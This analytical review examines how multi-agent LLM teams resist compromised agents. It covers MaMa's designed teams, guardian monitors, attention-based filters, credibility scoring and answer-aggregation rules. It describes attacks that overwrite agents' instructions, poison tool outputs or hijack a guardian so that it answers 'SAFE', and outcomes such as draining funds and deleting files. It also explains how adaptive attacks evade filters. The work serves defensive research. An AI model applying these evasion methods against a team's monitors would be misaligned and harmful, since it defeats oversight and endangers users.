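Each attacked score is the mean score under the five strongest attacks the attacker found. For the initial teams, these are the five strongest of 25 attempts, and Nöther and colleagues repeated the whole procedure three times. For the clean runs, they likewise averaged the five least safe of 25 episodes. This compares the worst runs without an attacker to the worst runs with one, which is fairer than comparing an average clean run to a worst-case attack.

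One compromised agent was enough to make the initial teams dangerous. The personal assistant sent enormous sums of money and saved to the user's device instructions for making the poison ricin. The travel team planned trips into areas hit by natural disasters. The newspaper told readers to buy a stock that it claimed had a guaranteed return of 600%, and the software company wrote and ran code that deleted every file on the user's machine.

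The designed teams did much better. In article writing and code generation, they were about as safe under attack as the initial teams were without an attack. The search recovered about two thirds of the safety lost to the attack in travel planning and about 80% in the personal assistant. A typical strong attack on the designed travel team still had some effect, but it was little worse than a minor annoyance.

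However, scores of 1, 4, 4, 5 and 5 also average 3.8, so the travel result is compatible with one attack in 25 ending in the worst category. An adversary that found such an attack would use it every time. But each attack ran only once in the design search, so a very low score might come from an unlucky run that the attacker couldn't reproduce. Running the worst few attacks many times each would show whether their low scores are repeatable.

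The winning design's score may also be partly due to luck, because it was chosen as the best of many. The tests with Gemma 3, which was not used in the design search, give some reassurance. The designed teams scored 4.13, 3.86, 4.26 and 4.00 under its attacks, in the order of the table. Only code generation was noticeably worse than before, and its scores varied considerably between runs.

The gain in safety came with little loss of quality. When nobody attacked them, the designed teams scored 4.1 for travel planning, 3.4 for the personal assistant, 3.8 for article writing and 3.6 for code generation. Quality stayed about level with the initial team in travel planning and rose in the other three environments. Nöther and colleagues also ran the search with quality as its only goal. The resulting teams were much less safe than MaMa's and only slightly better at their jobs, or in some cases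 worse. Repeated redesign therefore doesn't produce safety unless the designer also sees the attacks.

All these scores depend on judge models, which can be unreliable. In the benchmark paper, Nöther and colleagues compared methods for deciding whether an attack had succeeded. Simple rules that searched the record of tool calls for keywords agreed with human reviewers in 98 of 100 episodes, while a judge model agreed in only 80. The judge tended to miss successful attacks that differed slightly from the target, such as a message asking for payment information when the goal was credit card details. MaMa's judges rate overall harm instead of looking for one specified action, so the 80% figure doesn't directly apply to them.

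### Defences in the finished teams

Most of the agents the designer added exist to check other agents. Many of the finished teams divide a risky action among at least three members. One agent gives the instruction, another proposes the action, for example by drafting an email, and a third approves it. The bill-paying team works in essentially the same way.

As in that team, the division protects against one compromised agent only if the honest agents refuse to go along with it. If the adversary controls the agent that gives instructions, safety depends on whether the proposer or the approver recognises a harmful request. The BAD-ACTS experiments show how often honest agents fail to recognise one when it comes from a planner. The extra approver gives the team a second chance to catch the request, but it is also a language model, and a well-written message might persuade it.

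As a second line of defence, agents in the designed teams also have instructions to watch one another and to act if something goes wrong, including when the approver lets through something it shouldn't have. If the team has sent spam, for instance, another agent notices and sends an apology. This limits the damage from an embarrassing email, but it can't bring back money that has already left the account. The apology may also raise the safety score slightly, if a judge that sees both the spam and the apology is more lenient than one that sees only the spam.

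Other additions improve the work itself. One team gained a "Checklist Agent" that keeps track of which tasks are complete.

On his website, the first author writes that these defences are "discovered automatically, not hand-designed". Nöther and colleagues left the details to the designer, but they gave it instructions that mention approval and voting as examples of safety tools, and a shared notepad for recording approvals and votes. The search therefore shows that a language model can turn general security ideas into a working team and improve it by testing, but it is weaker evidence that the model would have come up with those ideas unprompted.

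The published instructions also appear to contain a copying error. For code generation, they list safety criteria from travel planning, such as whether the team booked irrelevant activities. If the experiment used this text, the designer had to infer what counted as unsafe code from the attacks and from the feedback of the judge, which had the correct criteria.

### Comparison with simpler defences

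The BAD-ACTS benchmark includes a defence called Guardian Agents, which adds one agent that reads every message between the others and answers "SAFE" or "UNSAFE". It is instructed to answer "UNSAFE" only if it is absolutely sure, and that answer immediately ends the episode. In the benchmark paper, Nöther and colleagues report that a guardian reduced attack success by 55% with Llama 70B, 63% with Mistral, 30% with Command-R and 27% with GPT-4.1. They found no significant effect on quality over 500 attack-free episodes per environment.

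A guardian can stop a harmful plan before anyone acts on it, and a developer can add one to an existing team in minutes. But it is a single point of failure, because an adversary that rewrites the guardian's prompt can make it answer "SAFE" to everything, leaving the team with only its original protections. In MaMa, the attacker can take over added reviewers like any other member, so a design that relies on one infallible reviewer will score badly.

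Least-privilege access stops a compromised weather agent from transferring money directly, but not from asking the bank agent to do it. It also doesn't stop a compromised bank agent from transferring money.

Nöther and colleagues compared the three approaches using the benchmark's targeted attacks, in which the adversary must make a particular agent perform a particular action. The benchmark uses fixed rules rather than a judge model to determine whether an attack succeeded, so the results also provide a check on the safety scores.

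| Environment | Least privilege and tool filters | Guardian Agents | MaMa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planning | 56% | 52% | 17% |
| Personal assistant | 39% | 31% | 15% |
| Article writing | 9% | 6% | 5% |
| Code generation | 47% | 45% | 25% |

The attacks succeeded least often against MaMa's teams in every environment, although the half-point advantage over the guardian in article writing is well within the variation between runs. The search did not include this kind of attack, so the teams' protection extends beyond harms the attacker chose for itself. An attack success rate of 25% is still high for a software team.

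The guardian did far worse here than in the benchmark paper. There, adding a guardian reduced attack success in travel planning by 57% with Llama 70B. Here, adding one to a team with restricted tools reduced it by only 7%. The two papers used different versions of Llama and different baseline teams, and restricting tools may already block the attacks that a guardian spots most easily. A guardian's effect seems to depend heavily on the team it joins.

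### Poisoned tools and different models

Nöther and colleagues also tested the designed teams against malicious instructions hidden in tool outputs, which leave f at zero. In travel planning, the attack succeeded 21% of the time against the tool restrictions, 10% against a guardian and less than 1% against MaMa's team. In the personal assistant, the figures were 46%, 30% and 24%. MaMa had no advantage in code generation, where all the defences allowed between 8% and 10% of attacks. A simple instruction to treat marked text as data had the lowest rate there. The attack never worked in article writing, even against the weakest defence, because the team uses its tools only at the end of an episode.

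The last of these tests kept f at one and changed the model that the team members run on. Nöther and colleagues took the designs they had found in a search with Llama 3.3 and tested them with GPT-5-mini, GLM-4.7-flash and Nemotron-3-Super, against both the Qwen3 and the Gemma 3 attackers. Safety stayed between 3.73 and 4.93 in every combination. They conclude that stronger models such as GPT-5-mini make better use of the defences, but GPT-5-mini was safer than Llama in four of the eight comparisons, equal in two and less safe in two.

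High scores with a new model also don't show how much of the safety comes from the design. A model that refuses harmful requests more often would make the initial team safer too, and the published comparison doesn't include initial teams with the new models. The results do show that the designs don't depend on quirks of Llama 3.3, which is useful to developers who expect to replace the model every few months.

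## The same teams attacked through more agents

All the scores so far come from tests against an attacker that controls one agent, the number the designer prepared for. Nöther and colleagues also took the best team from each environment, left it unchanged, and let the attacker overwrite more of its members. In the earlier notation, this goes from S(1, 1) to S(1, 2), S(1, 3) and beyond.

Most of the teams stayed safe with up to three compromised agents, and safety often fell steeply after that. Nöther and colleagues give the scores only in a chart, and their discussion doesn't name the exceptions. They place the steep drop above three agents in the text but above four in the chart's caption. Both could be true if safety starts to fall at four and falls faster at five. Either way, they claim that the protection lasts well past the single compromised agent it was built for.

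### Whether a hostile majority explains the drop

Nöther and colleagues say they expected the drop, because an adversary with more than three agents can control over half the team. That depends on the team's size. The starting teams resemble those they built for the BAD-ACTS benchmark, which range from five agents in travel planning to seven in code generation. The design search could then add or remove agents.

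| Agents in the team | Share compromised at f = 3 | At f = 4 | At f = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60% | 80% | 100% |
| 6 | 50% | 67% | 83% |
| 7 | 43% | 57% | 71% |
| 8 | 38% | 50% | 63% |
| 9 | 33% | 44% | 56% |

The adversary first gains a majority at f = 4 only if the team has six or seven agents. In a team of five, it has a majority at f = 3, where most teams were still safe. In a team of eight or nine, it needs f = 5, which fits the caption but not the text. So the explanation works for a travel team that gained one or two members. It works for a code generation team that kept its original seven and gained a reviewer only if the drop came at f = 5.

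It's also unclear why a majority should matter. Many of the finished teams, like the bill-paying team, rely on particular agents to approve particular actions, so the outcome depends more on which agents the adversary controls than on what share of the team they make up. But a larger coalition is more likely to include the approving agents, which could produce a drop at around half the team even if the majority itself has no effect.

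### What a second compromised agent adds

A second compromised agent helps the adversary only if it can do something the first one couldn't. In the travel team, compromised weather and recommender agents can both argue for a dangerous booking, but neither can make it. Two agents may be more persuasive than one, but the adversary still has to convince the honest ticketing agent. The number of compromised agents, f, can therefore rise without much change in what the adversary can do.

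Some of the team's protection is ordinary program code that the attacker can't change, including the tools, the communication graph and the function that decides who speaks next. If the email tool checks for a recorded approval before sending, it will do so no matter how many agents are hostile. A badly written check might accept an approval from any agent, but a single compromised agent could exploit that, so the original design search could have found the flaw.

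The designer may also have added spare protection because honest agents made mistakes. Whenever an attack persuaded an honest approver, the designer had a reason to add another check, and that check can also catch a hostile approver who approves an attack deliberately.

### Three agents can fill three roles

The finished teams usually divide work between an instructor, a proposer and an approver. With this split, safety should collapse at f = 3, because an adversary that controls all three roles doesn't have to deceive anyone. Even two compromised agents may be enough if the honest proposer drafts whatever the hostile instructor requests and the hostile approver accepts it. The split therefore doesn't explain why safety lasts until f = 3.

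Something else must therefore explain the safety scores at f = 3, possibly redundancy. In one example from Nöther and colleagues, the designer responded to attacks through the planner by adding a safety agent that filters the planner's instructions. If a team has both this filter and a separate approver, the adversary may need four agents to control every step, which would fit a drop that begins above three. But the redundancy only helps if both checks cover the same actions. If a compromised ticketing agent can propose a booking without going through the filter, the adversary needs only that agent and the approver.

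Honest agents might also repair the damage afterwards. How much they can repair varies between environments:

- In code generation, the judge assesses the code that the team committed last, so an honest programmer can replace malicious code with a clean version.
- In travel planning, an agent can cancel a booking, although the record still lists the purchase.
- The personal assistant's agents can remove a fake calendar event or rewrite a note, but they have no tool for recalling a bank transfer.
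- In article writing, the environment supplies a tool for publishing an article but none for withdrawing it.

If repair accounts for much of the safety at f = 3, code generation should hold up better than the personal assistant as f rises. But a coalition can prevent repair more easily than a lone attacker. In travel planning, an episode ends as soon as any agent writes "TERMINATE". One compromised agent can send a threatening email, and another can then end the episode if it gets a turn before an honest agent does.

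The remaining possibility is that some coalitions of three can defeat these teams, but the attacker didn't find those coalitions or found them too rarely to affect the reported score.

### How an average can hide a defeated team

As at f = 1, the mean success rate of the five strongest attacks can be well below 100% even when one of them always works. This matters more as f grows, because the share of coalitions that can succeed changes with f. Suppose a team has seven agents and only one trio can cause harm, by filling the roles of instructor, proposer and approver. That trio is one of 35 possible groups of three, but four of the 35 groups of four and six of the 21 groups of five include it.

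Suppose also that the attacker picks its coalition at random on each of 25 attempts, and that an attack scores 1 if the coalition contains the trio and 5 otherwise. The expected mean of the five strongest attacks is as follows.

| Compromised agents (f) | Expected reported safety | Safety under the best response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 2 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 3 | 4.4 | 1 |
| 4 | 2.8 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.1 | 1 |

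The adversary can defeat this team completely with three compromised agents (f = 3). The reported scores still stay high up to f = 3 and then drop steeply, as in the MaMa experiment. The drop occurs only because successful attacks become easier to find.

MaMa's attacker reads the design and learns from earlier attempts, so it should find an obvious trio much sooner than random choice would. An attack that works once may also fail another time or score below 1. The example therefore shows only that the published pattern doesn't rule out the MaMa teams having been defeated at f = 3. Reporting the single worst attack at each f would help show whether they were.

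### How hard the attacker searched

The attacker seems to have run a new search for each number of compromised agents. The published procedure takes that number as an input, and the attacker's prompt includes a request for new instructions for exactly that many agents.

The researchers chose 25 attempts because more attempts rarely produced stronger attacks and took much more computing time. They don't say whether they repeated this check with larger coalitions. For a team of seven with one compromised agent, 25 attempts allow three or four tries per agent. With three compromised agents, there are 35 possible trios, more than the number of attempts, and the attacker also has to write three sets of instructions that work together.

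They could have run more attacks on a finished team. Judging by the running times of the design search, 250 attacks on one team, ten times as many as they used, would take between about half a day and a day and a half on the same hardware. That is still much less work than designing the team.

The attacker's prompt also suits one compromised agent better than several. Under it, the attacker has to reason about "which agent to change" and describe the instructions for "the target agent". The prompt doesn't mention having compromised agents divide up the work, recognise one another or agree on a signal. The attacker could arrange this itself, since it writes the instructions for all of them, but a model that follows the prompt closely may just give three agents similar sabotage instructions. An attack that needs one compromised agent to approve another's harmful proposal would then happen only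 by luck.

Another problem is that the attacker has to change exactly f agents, whereas the formal game lets it change fewer. When f is three, it has to overwrite a third agent's instructions even if changing two agents would be enough. It could write instructions that keep the third agent doing its normal job, but it has to think of this and get the details right. If the instructions don't explain how to call the next agent, for example, the team may stall before anything harmful happens.

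A stalled team gets a high safety score, so some of the safety at f = 3 could come from stalling. Nöther and colleagues measured the quality of the teams' work during attacks by one compromised agent, and found that MaMa's teams worked better than the initial teams, though worse than when nobody attacked them. Measuring quality with two and three compromised agents would help to check whether the teams were still doing their jobs. If quality fell to almost nothing while safety stayed at 4, the teams were probably safe because they had stopped working.

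Each episode is also limited to 50 messages and tool calls. A coalition that has to get a harmful action past several reviewers may run out of turns, whereas a real attacker could often wait.

Errors by the judge model are a less likely explanation. Nöther and colleagues compared its safety ratings with human ratings of 50 episodes and found strong agreement, with a weighted kappa of 0.88 (1 is perfect agreement). Judge errors could produce the flat part of the curve only if the judge became much more lenient as f grew.

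### The undefended team at the same f

Measuring transfer also requires the undefended team's score at the same f, but Nöther and colleagues describe this test only for the designed teams. The scores at f = 1 still limit the missing values, because safety can't go below 1 and in principle can't rise with f.

In travel planning, the initial team scored 1.66 against one compromised agent, so S(0, 3) should lie between 1 and 1.66. For the personal assistant, it should lie between 1 and 1.53. If the designed team in either environment still scored 3.5 at f = 3, it would have kept at least 1.8 points of protection, so the missing baseline matters little here.

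It matters much more in code generation, where the initial team scored 3.20 against one compromised agent. If a designed team scored 3.5 at f = 3, its defences could account for anywhere from 0.3 to 2.5 of those points. Article writing falls in between, with an initial score of 2.46. These limits are rough because they assume that the searches found attacks close to the best response.

If an adversary can compromise two agents in a Guardian Agents team, it could take over the guardian and still have another agent to attack with. MaMa's teams spread their checks over more members and might do better in this situation, but the published comparison covers only one compromised agent, so it doesn't show whether they would.

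### Teams designed against two or three compromised agents

A developer who expects the adversary to control three agents could instead run the design search with three compromised agents from the start. Nöther and colleagues tried this in the final version of their paper. The table shows quality, then safety, for teams with design numbers of one, two and three.

| Environment | Designed against 1 | Designed against 2 | Designed against 3 |
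|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planning | 4.1 / 3.8 | 3.4 / 3.9 | 3.6 / 4.0 |
| Personal assistant | 3.4 / 4.0 | 3.2 / 4.6 | 1.5 / 4.2 |
| Article writing | 3.8 / 4.3 | 3.7 / 4.5 | 3.5 / 4.0 |
| Code generation | 3.6 / 4.6 | 3.0 / 4.0 | 2.8 / 4.0 |

They conclude that designing against more adversaries makes teams safer but lowers the quality of their work. Average quality across the four environments does fall, from 3.7 to 3.3 and then to 2.9. The gain in safety is harder to see. The average safety score stays between 4.0 and 4.3, and teams designed against three compromised agents scored lower on safety in article writing and code generation than those designed against one.

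Nöther and colleagues don't state how many compromised agents each team faced in the test, and the meaning of the safety scores depends on that number. The first column closely matches the earlier results for one compromised agent, apart from a slightly higher score for the personal assistant, so they probably didn't test every team against three. If each team faced the number it was designed for, the columns are S(1, 1), S(2, 2) and S(3, 3), and the stable scores are a real achievement because the attacks became stronger. If every team faced one compromised agent, preparing for more than one improved the scores very little.

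The first reading is more natural, because the design search already produces these scores. It also allows a check on the main result. The search picks the team with the highest sum of quality and safety. For the personal assistant designed against three compromised agents, that sum is 5.7. The assistant designed against one has a quality of 3.4, so it would need a safety score of only 2.3 against three compromised agents to match it. The safety score needed is 3.5 for travel planning, 3.7 for article writing and 3.2 for code generation.

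If the original teams really stayed safe against three compromised agents, most of them probably matched or beat the teams designed for that situation. Developers could then design against one compromised agent and keep the higher quality. But it would also mean that the search against three compromised agents failed to find designs as good as those the easier search had already produced.

The personal assistant is the clearest sign of a poor search. Its tasks are to pay an electricity bill, look up the dates of a conference and add them to the calendar, and make a shopping list with bread on it. A quality score of 1.5 means it completed very little of this. An assistant that did nothing would score about 6 in total and beat the chosen design. The search against one compromised agent also missed a better design. The assistant designed against two scored 7.8 in total, compared with 7.4 for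 the one designed against one, and it should be at least as safe against one attacker as against two.

The search may have needed more than 25 generations. It had the same number however many agents were compromised, and a team that can withstand three probably needs more changes than a team that can withstand one. The limit of 50 messages and tool calls also puts large teams at a disadvantage, because every extra review uses up turns that the agents need for their work. This may explain part of the loss of quality. Without the limit, extra reviewers might add time and computing costs instead of leaving tasks unfinished.

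A fuller comparison would test all three teams in each environment against one, two and three compromised agents, with the same number of attempts each time. The most useful comparison would be between S(1, 3) and S(3, 3). If they were close even after a much longer search for attacks, designing against one compromised agent would be enough for these environments. If S(3, 3) were much higher, the gap would show how much safety a developer loses by preparing for only one, and the quality scores would show how much quality the developer would have to give up to regain it.

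## Filtering, trust scoring and voting as attackers increase

MaMa makes a team safer by redesigning it. Other defences keep the team's design and add a rule for deciding which messages to deliver or which answer to accept. If the rule assesses each message separately, the number of agents sending false messages shouldn't matter much, so safety should decline gradually as f rises. Safety should drop more sharply if the rule relies on agreement between agents, because a large enough coalition can fake that agreement.

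### Scoring each message separately

*To trust or not to trust* (He, Dai and colleagues, 2025) describes A-Trust, a filter that estimates whether a message is trustworthy from the attention a language model gives it. The model's attention heads determine how much weight each earlier word gets. He, Dai and colleagues found that unreliable messages tend to attract more attention than reliable ones, and that different faults activate different heads.

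A separate model, Llama 3.1 8B by default, reads each message together with the task and the earlier messages. A-Trust records how much attention each of the model's 32 heads gives to the message, averaged over the model's layers. Six small statistical models use these 32 numbers to estimate the probabilities that the message is false, illogical, irrelevant, biased, unclear or badly written. A-Trust blocks the message if any probability is above its threshold. He and colleagues built a set of more than 20,000 examples, in which each unreliable message had exactly one of the six faults, and trained each statistical model on about 3,000 of them. A-Trust has no design number, because none of its settings depends on how many agents are compromised.

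They tested it on teams of four agents that could all message one another, with one, two and then three agents compromised. They used four existing attacks, none of which adapts to the filter:

- AiTM (Agent-in-the-Middle) intercepts an agent's messages and rewrites them so that the team refuses to do its task. It controls the messages and not the agent, so f here is the number of agents whose messages the attacker rewrites.
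- AutoTransform rewrites an agent's instructions so that it makes subtle errors.
- AutoInject inserts errors into an agent's messages.
- NetSafe makes an agent spread misinformation.

The table gives results on physics questions. The three figures in each cell are for f = 1, 2 and 3. AiTM succeeds if the team refuses to answer, and the other attacks succeed if it answers wrongly.

| Attack | Malicious messages caught (%) | Attack success, no defence (%) | Attack success, A-Trust (%) |
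|---|---|---|---|
| AiTM | 85.4 / 81.5 / 77.6 | 94.6 / 96.3 / 97.2 | 23.5 / 26.1 / 28.4 |
| AutoTransform | 80.5 / 78.3 / 75.5 | 68.3 / 73.6 / 75.7 | 47.9 / 49.2 / 52.4 |
| AutoInject | 87.7 / 86.2 / 83.8 | 74.5 / 76.3 / 77.4 | 49.1 / 50.4 / 54.2 |
| NetSafe | 82.7 / 80.5 / 78.1 | 63.9 / 67.3 / 69.8 | 46.8 / 48.6 / 49.1 |

He and colleagues write that AiTM's success stays below 25% with three compromised agents, but in their full results it is 28.4% on physics and 27.5% on a set of maths problems. The filter still keeps nearly all its protective effect, measured by the reduction in attack success. It lowers AiTM's success by 71 percentage points with one compromised agent and by 69 with three. For the other attacks, the reduction is between 17 and 25 points with one compromised agent and between 21 and 23 with three.

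The success rates of about 50% overstate the harm from the attacks, because the undefended team answers 39.6% of the questions wrongly even without an attack. With A-Trust, the error rate without an attack is 42.6% in the one-agent test, 44.7% in the two-agent test and 46.3% in the three-agent test. The number of compromised agents shouldn't affect a run without an attack, so something else must have changed between the tests. This rise in the error rate without an attack is about as large as the rise under attack, so the extra attackers may have done even less harm than appears from the table.

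### Why a message filter doesn't need an honest majority

A-Trust can work even when most messages come from compromised agents because, like an email spam filter, it doesn't judge a message by how many others make the same claim. If it blocks the messages of three compromised agents, a fourth, uncompromised agent can do the task as if it were alone. Compromised agents still have some indirect influence, because the filter uses earlier messages as context for later ones.

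More attackers still send more false messages, so more get through. At a detection rate of 85.4%, a single AiTM message has about a 15% chance of getting past the filter. At 77.6%, the chance that at least one of three messages gets through is about 53% if the filter's errors are independent. But AiTM's success rises by only five points. Either the filter tends to miss several messages on the same question, or one false message usually isn't enough to stop the team.

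This kind of filter depends on three conditions, none of which involves a majority. The attacker must not control the filter, at least one honest agent must be able to do the task, and the filter must be able to recognise a false message from the information it has. The last condition is often the hardest to meet. At the threshold He and colleagues chose, the attention score for factual errors caught 91% of them but also flagged 33% of acceptable messages. They therefore sent uncertain cases to another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, which checked the facts with Google Search. A web search can correct a false claim about physics, but only an agent that can see the original bill can detect that a compromised drafter has replaced the electricity company's account number.

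He and colleagues discuss attacks that adapt to the filter but leave testing them to future work. They argue that an attacker would need access to the trust scores to write messages that get past it, and they consider such access unrealistic. But the attack that Wang and colleagues built works with a private copy of the defended system. An attacker could probably build a good imitation of A-Trust, because its default model is freely available and its training examples are public.

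### Learning which agents to trust

A-Trust also records each agent's messages. In one experiment, He and colleagues removed any agent with more than 80% of its messages flagged over the last 20 questions. This removed every compromised agent and no honest ones, and it cut AiTM's success to below 3%. The attackers in this experiment misbehaved all the time. If an AiTM attacker tampered with an agent's messages only on every other question, about 48% of that agent's messages would be flagged, at the detection and false-alarm rates in the physics test. This is below the threshold, so the agent would stay in the team, although the filter would still block most of its false messages.

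Credibility scoring gives past behaviour a larger role. Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh (2025), in *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring*, start every agent with a score of 0.5. The team answers a question, giving more weight to agents with higher scores, and receives a reward between −1 for a bad answer and 1 for a good one. The program then updates each agent's score:

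new score = old score × (1 + η × contribution × reward)

Here η controls how fast scores change, and the contribution is the agent's estimated share in producing the team's answer. If the agents work separately, the program can calculate contributions as Shapley values. An agent's Shapley value is the average change in reward from adding its answer to every possible combination of the other answers. If the agents talk to one another, this calculation would require rerunning the team for every combination, so a judge model reads the conversation and estimates the contributions.

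Suppose three of five agents are compromised and initially control the answer. Each compromised agent has a contribution of 0.3, each honest agent has a contribution of 0.05, and η is 0.5. After a wrong answer with a reward of −1, each compromised agent loses 15% of its score and each honest agent loses 2.5%. If the contributions stay the same, the two honest agents can take control, but only after three wrong answers, when their combined weight slightly exceeds that of the three compromised agents (0.93 against 0.92).

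The method needs a reliable reward after each round. Ebrahimi and colleagues used GPT-4o mini, a stronger model than the team members, to score the final answers. In practice, feedback may arrive late or be wrong. For example, a household may not learn that a payment went to the wrong account until the electricity company sends a reminder. If a compromised agent fools the judge, its false answer earns a positive reward and the agent gains credibility.

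Attackers that behave well at first can save their wrong answers for the most valuable tasks. If all five agents in the example contribute equally to good answers, their scores reach the maximum of 1 after eight rounds. The compromised agents then have the same advantage as at the start, three equal votes against two, and can again cause about three wrong answers before they lose control. Attackers that run on a stronger model than the honest agents could do better than this, because they may earn more credibility before they attack.

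In the main experiments by Ebrahimi and colleagues, three of the five agents in a team were compromised, so the results show whether credibility scoring can overcome a hostile majority, not how protection changes with the number of compromised agents. The compromised agents had fixed instructions to introduce subtle errors. The researchers tested three small models on maths, multiple-choice and research questions. Most of the accuracy gains from adding credibility scores to the coordinator were between 5 and 20 percentage points. Qwen 2.5 agents, for example, went from 65% to 75.5% on school maths problems. In one setting, accuracy fell by 7 points.

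Simple majority voting came second in one of the comparisons, even though three of the five voters were compromised. Those three should win every vote if they agree on the same wrong answer. The result suggests that they often gave different wrong answers, which left the two honest agents as the largest group that agreed. If so, the experiments don't show how well credibility scoring would work against attackers that coordinate.

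### Choosing the answer with the closest neighbours

SecMAS, Wang and colleagues' rule for combining answers, scores each answer by adding up its similarities to its closest neighbours, so it relies on agreement. When two of ten agents were compromised, the number the rule was designed to handle, attacks succeeded in no more than about 2% of tasks in any of the five subject areas. This held even for adaptive attacks by an adversary that knew the rule and the honest answers.

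Wang and colleagues also proved a limit on how far the accepted answer can be from the correct one. Similarity runs from −1 to 1, with 1 for vectors that point in the same direction. If every honest answer has a similarity of more than 1 − ε to the correct answer, the accepted answer has a similarity of more than

1 − C²ε, where C = 1 + 2√((m − f − 2) / (m − 2f − 1))

In this formula, m is the size of the group and f is the largest number of compromised agents the rule allows for. As f rises, the limit weakens slowly at first and then quickly. For a group of ten, C² is 9 at f = 1, 10.2 at f = 2, 13 at f = 3 and 25 at f = 4, and there is no guarantee at f = 5. Larger groups help a little if f stays at 2, since C² falls from 14.7 with six agents to 10.2 with ten and 9.4 with twenty.

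In practice, the theorem may guarantee very little. Without any attack, the teams' final answers averaged about 0.78 in similarity to the correct ones. If individual honest answers are about as far off, ε is roughly 0.2, and the theorem's limit at f = 2 is below −1, the lowest similarity possible. The good results at f = 2 are therefore better evidence for SecMAS than the theorem.

A calculation shows what could happen to the same rule, still set for two compromised agents and six neighbours, as f rises. Suppose any two honest answers have a similarity of 0.8, and the compromised agents all send the same false answer, which has a similarity of 1 to its copies and 0.6 to each honest answer.

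| Compromised agents (f) | Score of the false answer | Score of an honest answer | Accepted answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 | 4.8 | Honest |
| 2 | 4.0 | 4.8 | Honest |
| 3 | 4.4 | 4.8 | Honest |
| 4 | 4.8 | 4.6 | False |
| 5 | 5.2 | 4.4 | False |

The rule still works with one more compromised agent than it was designed for, but it fails completely at f = 4, even though six of the ten agents are honest. The coalition has an advantage because its copies match exactly, while honest agents word their answers differently. Setting the rule for four compromised agents wouldn't help, because it would then count only four neighbours and the false answer would win by 3.6 to 3.2.

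The failure point depends on how similar the answers are. Wang and colleagues gave each agent one of six models at random, which should make the honest agents less likely to share a mistake. But different models may also word correct answers differently, which would make it easier for a coalition to win. If the similarity between honest answers falls from 0.8 to 0.7, the false answer already wins at f = 3.

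The adversary can also choose a false answer that closely resembles the honest ones. If the honest answers have a similarity of 0.8 to each other, two identical false answers win when their similarity to the honest answers is above 0.76. A payment order with one wrong digit might well be that similar. Wang and colleagues' attack almost never succeeded at f = 2, so either the honest answers in their tasks were more alike than in this example or the search didn't find such a false answer.

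### Letting each agent assess its neighbours

Lee and colleagues built SAC, a filter for teams without a manager. Each agent sends its answer to its neighbours, then uses its own model to rate every answer it has received, and its own, from 0 to 1. It discards the lowest-rated answers, up to the design number, F, but only those it rated below its own. It then revises its answer using the ones that remain. The agents repeat this for six rounds. They ignore one another's stated confidence, so an attacker gains nothing by claiming to be certain.

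In one experiment, Lee and colleagues kept F at 3 and raised the number of compromised agents, f, from one to three in a team of seven. They used three communication graphs: MERG, which was designed to be robust, a complete graph, in which every agent hears from every other, and a random graph. The table shows how often a majority vote among the honest agents gave the right answer to a maths problem for each f. The last column gives the results for the older rule that relies on stated confidence.

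| Graph | SAC (%) | Stated-confidence rule (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MERG | 96.7 / 83.3 / 83.3 | 40.0 / 43.3 / 50.0 |
| Complete | 86.7 / 83.3 / 93.3 | 36.7 / 43.3 / 60.0 |
| Random | 86.7 / 90.0 / 86.7 | 46.7 / 40.0 / 53.3 |

SAC shows no consistent decline. The results are noisy because there were only 30 problems, and the largest fall, from 96.7% to 83.3%, is a difference of four problems. Lee and colleagues say the pattern is consistent with their robustness condition limiting the adversary's influence. But all three graphs meet that condition, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the graph from the effect of the ratings.

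The method of increasing f also made the test easier. The team always had four strong honest agents, and each added compromised agent replaced a weak honest one. The weak agents ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old model that solved only about a quarter of the problems in a similar test. The compromised agents sent stored answers from a weak model and claimed complete confidence in them. SAC ignores claimed confidence, so for SAC each step replaced one source of poor answers with another. The number of unreliable agents stayed at three, the number F allows for.

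The stated-confidence rule generally did better as f rose, even though the attack was designed to exploit it. An adversary gains nothing by controlling fewer agents, so this improvement shows that the attack made poor use of the extra agents. Removing weak honest agents may also have helped the rule.

Lee and colleagues ran a harder test with three compromised agents and four honest ones, which used GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model. The honest agents solved every problem in a set of competition maths problems before exchanging messages. Afterwards, they solved 93% with SAC and 10% with the stated-confidence rule. SAC prevented most of the loss, but the honest agents would have done slightly better by ignoring the other agents. Communication is more useful when some honest agents are weak. In a test on 500 maths problems with one compromised agent, SAC raised the weak agents' accuracy from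 43% to 60% on the MERG graph, and the strong agents' from 68% to 71%.

If no agent has more than F unreliable neighbours, SAC guarantees that each agent rates every answer it keeps at least as high as the lowest-rated answer it received from a reliable agent. A persuasive wrong answer can meet this condition, and researchers have weakened SAC with a specially trained adversary. SAC doesn't necessarily fail as soon as f exceeds F. An honest agent might then keep some false answers, but it can still give them low ratings and stick with its own answer.

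### Whether weak attacks explain the mild declines

A-Trust's results fit the predicted gradual decline, and the SecMAS calculation fits the predicted sharp one. However, the A-Trust attacks gained little from extra compromised agents even without a defence. AiTM already succeeded on 94.6% of the undefended team's questions at f = 1, so it had almost no room to improve. The other three attacks gained between 3 and 7 percentage points from two more compromised agents. A test with these attacks would probably show a mild decline for almost any filter that catches most of their messages.

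Wang and colleagues' experiments show that testing against fixed attacks can make a defence look stronger than it is. In DecentLLMs, one of the rules they tested, several evaluator models score each answer separately, and the manager accepts the answer with the best score. With two of ten agents compromised, four existing attacks, including AiTM, succeeded in 5% to 15% of tasks. Wang and colleagues' adaptive attack, ReMA, succeeded in about half the tasks when the attacker knew nothing about the honest answers, the rule or the manager's model. ReMA succeeded in 90% to 94% of tasks when the attacker knew all three.

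ReMA also worked against a rule that removes any answer a detector flags as a hidden instruction and then summarises the rest, succeeding in 79% to 85% of tasks even when the attacker didn't know which model the manager used. Both rules assess each answer separately, and both failed with only 20% of the group compromised. SecMAS, which compares answers with one another, withstood the same kind of attack.

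A-Trust might do better than these rules, since the attention inside a model may be harder to manipulate than its stated opinion. But if an attacker learned to write false messages that reliably got past A-Trust, one compromised agent might be enough. The curve would then be almost flat again, this time because the attack nearly always succeeded. For filters of this kind, the quality of the false messages may matter much more than the number of agents sending them.

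The reverse may be true of SecMAS. At f = 2, a sophisticated attack failed, but at f = 4 or 5 the attackers may only need to send the same wrong answer. It is therefore reasonable to expect the contrast between gradual and sharp declines when the attack is fixed and fairly weak. Against an attacker that adapts, a filter that assesses each message separately could fail with fewer compromised agents than a rule based on agreement.

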